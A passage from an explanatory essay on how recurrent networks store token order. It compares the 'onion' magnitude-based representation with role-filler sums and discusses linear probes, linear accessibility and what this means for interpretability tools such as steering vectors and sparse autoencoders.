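=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}
$$

To read the token at a position, one multiplies the matrix by an unbinding vector, whose dot product is 1 with that position's role and 0 with every other role. For the second position this vector is (0, 1), which picks out the second column. In "b d" that column is (0, 1), or d. For the first position the vector is (1, −1), which subtracts the second column from the first and gives (1, 0), or b. Unbinding recovers both tokens exactly even though the two roles overlap.

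Unbinding is linear. In an appendix, Zhang and McCoy show that it is exact when the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Linear independence requires at least as many role dimensions as positions.

One could also give each token–position pair its own unrelated vector and add those, which would take 270 vectors in the repeat task. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues think large language models are unlikely to do this, because the models would have to learn every combination separately. The sums these researchers fitted to networks also worked for combinations missing from the fitting data, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence. An onion also reuses its token vectors at every position.

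### The onion as binding with a single number

In a pure onion, the role reduces to a single number, and binding is ordinary multiplication. With scales of 1 and 0.4, "b d" becomes (1, 0.4) and "d b" becomes (0.4, 1). The state is still a sum of bound tokens and records their order.

Exact unbinding, however, is no longer possible. Any two non-zero numbers are linearly dependent, because each is a multiple of the other:

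$$
s_2 = \frac{s_2}{s_1}\, s_1
$$

An unbinding number u for the second position would have to satisfy $s_1 u = 0$ and $s_2 u = 1$. The first equation makes u zero, which contradicts the second. A more complicated linear map M doesn't help. To recover any filler f from the second position and ignore it in the first, M would need

$$
s_2\,M f = f \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_1\,M f = 0
$$

and these equations also contradict each other.

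McCoy, Soulos and colleagues point out that unbinding can still be quite accurate when the roles aren't independent. This can help when the role vectors point in different directions, but the onion's roles are single numbers, which all lie on one line, so multiplying the onion state by any u only makes it longer or shorter. With u = 2.5, for example, "b d" gives 2.5 of b and 1 of d, so b is still the strongest token.

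The algebra is less clear-cut for trained networks, where each channel can have its own scale. Each term of the onion edit, $s_j \odot E[a]$, is the diagonal of the tensor product $E[a] \otimes s_j$, so a state made of these terms is still a linear function of a role-filler sum. If the channels decay at different rates, the nine scale vectors, which act as the roles, can be linearly independent. But a 64-unit state keeps only 64 of the 4,096 products in each tensor product, so independent roles don't guarantee that a linear map can recover the tokens.

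Slots and spirals fit the same formula as the onion representation, with different scale vectors, so evidence that a state is a role-filler sum doesn't favour any of the three accounts of how position is stored.

### Replacing the encoder with a sum

McCoy and colleagues began fitting such sums to recurrent networks in their study of digit sequences, where a sum could replace the GRU that read the digits. Their method can fail, as it did with GRUs they trained to read and write in both directions. Those networks got 83% of sequences right, but none of the six role schemes described them well. In four networks that encode English sentences, a sum that ignored word order did nearly as well as most sums with roles.

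Zhang and McCoy extended the method to networks on which linear probes do poorly. They trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs with 256 units to copy or reverse sequences of six tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 20. Each model used an encoder to read the sequence and a decoder to write the output, and all of them reached perfect accuracy on the task. They then used a separate linear probe for each position to predict its token from the encoder's final state. The table shows the probes' accuracy in percent, where chance is 5%.

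| Position in the input | GRU, copying | GRU, reversing | LSTM, copying | LSTM, reversing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 58.7 | 100.0 | 65.9 |
| 2 | 100.0 | 85.8 | 97.8 | 70.6 |
| 3 | 99.9 | 91.5 | 91.1 | 75.4 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 86.7 | 87.1 |
| 5 | 94.3 | 100.0 | 85.1 | 98.9 |
| 6 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 96.2 | 100.0 |

In the plain recurrent networks, the probes got at least 99.8% right at every position.

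Zhang and McCoy then fitted a role-filler sum to each encoder's states and gave it to the original decoder in place of the real state. The GRU and LSTM decoders produced 99.9% to 100% of whole sequences correctly from these sums. In the reversing GRU, a linear probe found the first token only 58.7% of the time, but the decoder got 99.96% of whole sequences right from the fitted sum. Zhang and McCoy conclude that role-filler sums can capture structures like the one Csordás and colleagues found.

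The probes do best on the token the network must output first, and in the reversing networks their accuracy falls steadily towards the last token output. Shrinking magnitudes would produce this pattern, but so would slots that get smaller or overlap more, and Zhang and McCoy didn't measure magnitudes. These networks are also far from using a pure onion representation. If errors are independent, the probes for the copying GRU would get about 89% of whole sequences right, compared with 1% for the 64-unit GRUs in the repeat task.

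Even when a trained probe scores low, a better linear map may exist. Zhang and McCoy also computed probes from the fitted sums, without training them as classifiers. For the first token in the reversing LSTM, the computed probe scored 75.6%, almost ten points more than the trained one, so training had not found the best linear map. Elsewhere, the computed and trained probes mostly did worse at the same positions, which suggests that the fitted sums reproduce much of what makes those positions hard to read.

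No one has yet fitted a full role-filler sum to the small GRUs of Csordás and colleagues. The onion edit comes closest, since it replaces one term of such a sum. Anyone who tries the full fit should judge it by the decoder's output rather than by the variance explained. At a decay of 0.4, the first two tokens account for about 97% of the variance in an idealised onion state, because variance depends on the square of the scale. A sum could therefore explain nearly all the variance and still miss every token from the third onward.

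The number of role dimensions could also be a test, since a pure onion needs one and nine independent slots need nine. Zhang and McCoy always used more role dimensions than roles, to make unbinding possible, so their results don't show how few would be enough. Momeni and colleagues came close to this test when they compared scale functions for their word-repeating LSTM. One curve shared by all channels amounts to a one-dimensional role, and mixtures of several curves, which did better, amount to roles with more dimensions. Running the same comparison on the small GRUs would measure how close they are to a pure onion.

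### Sums, linear reading and separate subspaces

Much of the disagreement goes away once one separates three properties that the word "linear" can refer to.

| Format | State is a sum of token–position vectors | A linear map can read each token | A rotation gives each position its own dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slots at right angles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent but tilted subspaces | Yes | Yes | No |
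| Pure onion | Yes | Only the first token | No |

Networks can have some of these properties without the others. In the 256-unit GRUs with feedback, a linear probe can decode most sequences but single-token swaps usually fail, so linear readability doesn't guarantee exchangeable subspaces. *Beyond Decodability* describes vision models whose features a linear map can read, although the state may not be a sum of parts. An onion is the reverse, a sum of parts that a linear map can't read.

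The distinction that Garg and colleagues draw between linear representation and linear accessibility captures this contrast. If $a_j$ is the vector of feature j, $z_j$ its value and $b_i$ the probe vector for feature i, the probe returns

$$
\hat z_i = \sum_j z_j\,\langle b_i, a_j\rangle
$$

so it works if $\langle b_i, a_i\rangle$ is close to 1 and the products with all the other features' vectors are close to 0.

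Suppose each pair such as "d in second place" is a feature that is either 0 or 1. An onion state then represents these features linearly, with vectors $s_j e_a$, where $s_j$ is the scale for position j and $e_a$ is the vector of token a. But the vectors for d in first and second place are parallel, and the second is 0.4 times as long as the first. A linear probe that returns 1 for d in second place therefore returns 1/0.4 = 2.5 for d in first place, so "d in second place" is linearly represented but not linearly accessible.

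Garg and colleagues note that researchers have often treated linear representation and linear accessibility as equivalent. They quote the 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues that popularised the linear representation hypothesis, which describes accessibility as a benefit of linear representation. The onion is a simple example of linear representation without linear accessibility.

However, their theorem about the extra dimensions that linear reading requires doesn't explain the onion. With nine active features and an error of 0.5, the lower bound applies only if there are more than 14,000 features in total, but the repeat task has 270. The theorem also concerns the best possible arrangement of vectors, whereas a pure onion couldn't be read linearly however large the state was.

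Csordás and colleagues call the onion representation non-linear because different positions share the same subspace, while Zhang and McCoy include it in their "multi-dimensionally linear" format because the hidden state is a sum of features. Both claims can be true. Csordás and colleagues themselves describe the step from onion features back to the hidden state as "a simple weighted sum", and only the step from the state to the features is non-linear. The number of dimensions doesn't explain the disagreement, since Csordás and colleagues already allow a token to fill a subspace of several dimensions.

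### Olah's definition

To explain why a counterexample would matter, Csordás and colleagues quote Chris Olah, who wrote that it would be "back to the drawing board" if representations turned out not to be mathematically linear. In that note, published in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah gives two requirements for a linear representation. Features must combine by addition, and scaling a feature's vector must change the feature's intensity.

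Olah considered a third requirement, that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity apart from some noise. He left it out because he wasn't sure how to formalise it or whether it belonged in the definition. So the onion isn't non-linear in his sense just because linear probes fail.

The onion fits the intensity requirement less well. In the hand-built example, a d in third place has magnitude 0.16. Multiplying it by 6.25 turns it into a d in first place, not a more intense d in third place. Olah says that scaling a vector moves it along a ray with a fixed meaning, and that changes of meaning should come from changes of angle. In an onion, moving along a ray changes the token's position. This seems a better reason to call the onion non-linear under Olah's definition than the one Csordás and colleagues give, that no direction isolates a position.

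### Choosing different features

This objection assumes that the features are tokens at particular positions. The features could instead be the total amounts of each symbol in the state. For "b d b c", these amounts are 1.16 of b, 0.4 of d and 0.064 of c. If the 30 token vectors are at right angles, the onion representation is linear in these features in all the senses above. The state is a sum, a linear map reads every amount exactly, each amount has its own direction, and scaling along that direction changes only that amount. The GRU's output layer also compares scores of roughly this kind to choose the next token.

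The definition of features in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) leads to the same description. It splits a feature with several dimensions into smaller ones if a rotation reveals a part that is often exactly zero while the rest varies. In an idealised onion, any given symbol is missing from nearly three-quarters of nine-token sequences, and its amount is then zero. The definition therefore splits the 30-dimensional state into 30 amounts, one for each symbol, and the positions don't appear as features.

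A representation that seemed non-linear has turned out to be linear once researchers chose different features. Lee and colleagues describe an example from a small GPT model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes classifying pieces as black or white were right only 62% to 75% of the time, which suggested a non-linear code. When researchers instead used linear probes to classify pieces as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, accuracy reached 99%.

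The onion is a harder case than Othello, where the new features gave the whole board once one knew whose turn it was. In the onion, the amounts don't directly give what the task requires, because the order of the tokens is encoded in their sizes. To work out where b occurs, one has to split 1.16 into 1 and 0.16, which is the same non-linear step as before.

Lewis Smith anticipated this kind of move in the comments on *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. He wrote that one could probably rescue the hypothesis with a vaguer definition of "feature", and that people often do. He would count a mechanism as evidence against the strong form if it were hard to express using directions that each have a specific function. By that test, the onion is only a moderate problem for the strong form. Thirty directions with one function each are enough to describe a single output step, in which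 the network picks the largest amount and then reduces it. They don't explain the size of the reduction, which depends on the position, or directly show which token comes fifth.

### Tools that assume linear features

Lee and colleagues describe three versions of the linear representation hypothesis from Kiho Park and colleagues, which correspond fairly closely to different tools. In the first, all changes in a concept lie in a shared subspace. In the second, a linear probe can measure the concept, and in the third, adding a vector can change it. Park and colleagues showed that a suitable way of measuring angles unifies the three, but they analyzed only the last layer of a language model.

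In a pure onion, not all of these versions hold. Changing the second token from b to d always moves the state along the same line, and adding the right vector makes the change. But a linear probe can't identify which of the two tokens is there. A linear probe can therefore fail even when the information is present and steering works.

Researchers often increase the strength of a steering vector to get more of an effect, but in an onion, a different strength corresponds to a different position, so this would produce a different sequence. Methods that erase a concept by deleting its direction would remove a symbol from every position at once.

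A sparse autoencoder trained on an idealised onion might learn one feature per symbol and rebuild the state almost perfectly. Someone who interpreted each feature's strength as the model's confidence that the symbol was present would miss the order of the symbols. Zhang and McCoy show how to compute an autoencoder from a fitted role-filler sum, with one feature for each filler-role pair. Their method worked well on sentences in language models, but it begins with unbinding, so it couldn't separate the positions of a pure onion.

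This problem didn't arise in the language models that Zhang and McCoy tested. They used sentences such as "the linguist will see the student" and trained linear probes to identify the subject, verb and object from a single vector. On Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, each probe was right at least 99.8% of the time. This fits Geiger and colleagues' remark that no non-linear case was known in such models. But the test is easy, because the model has thousands of dimensions in which to separate three words.
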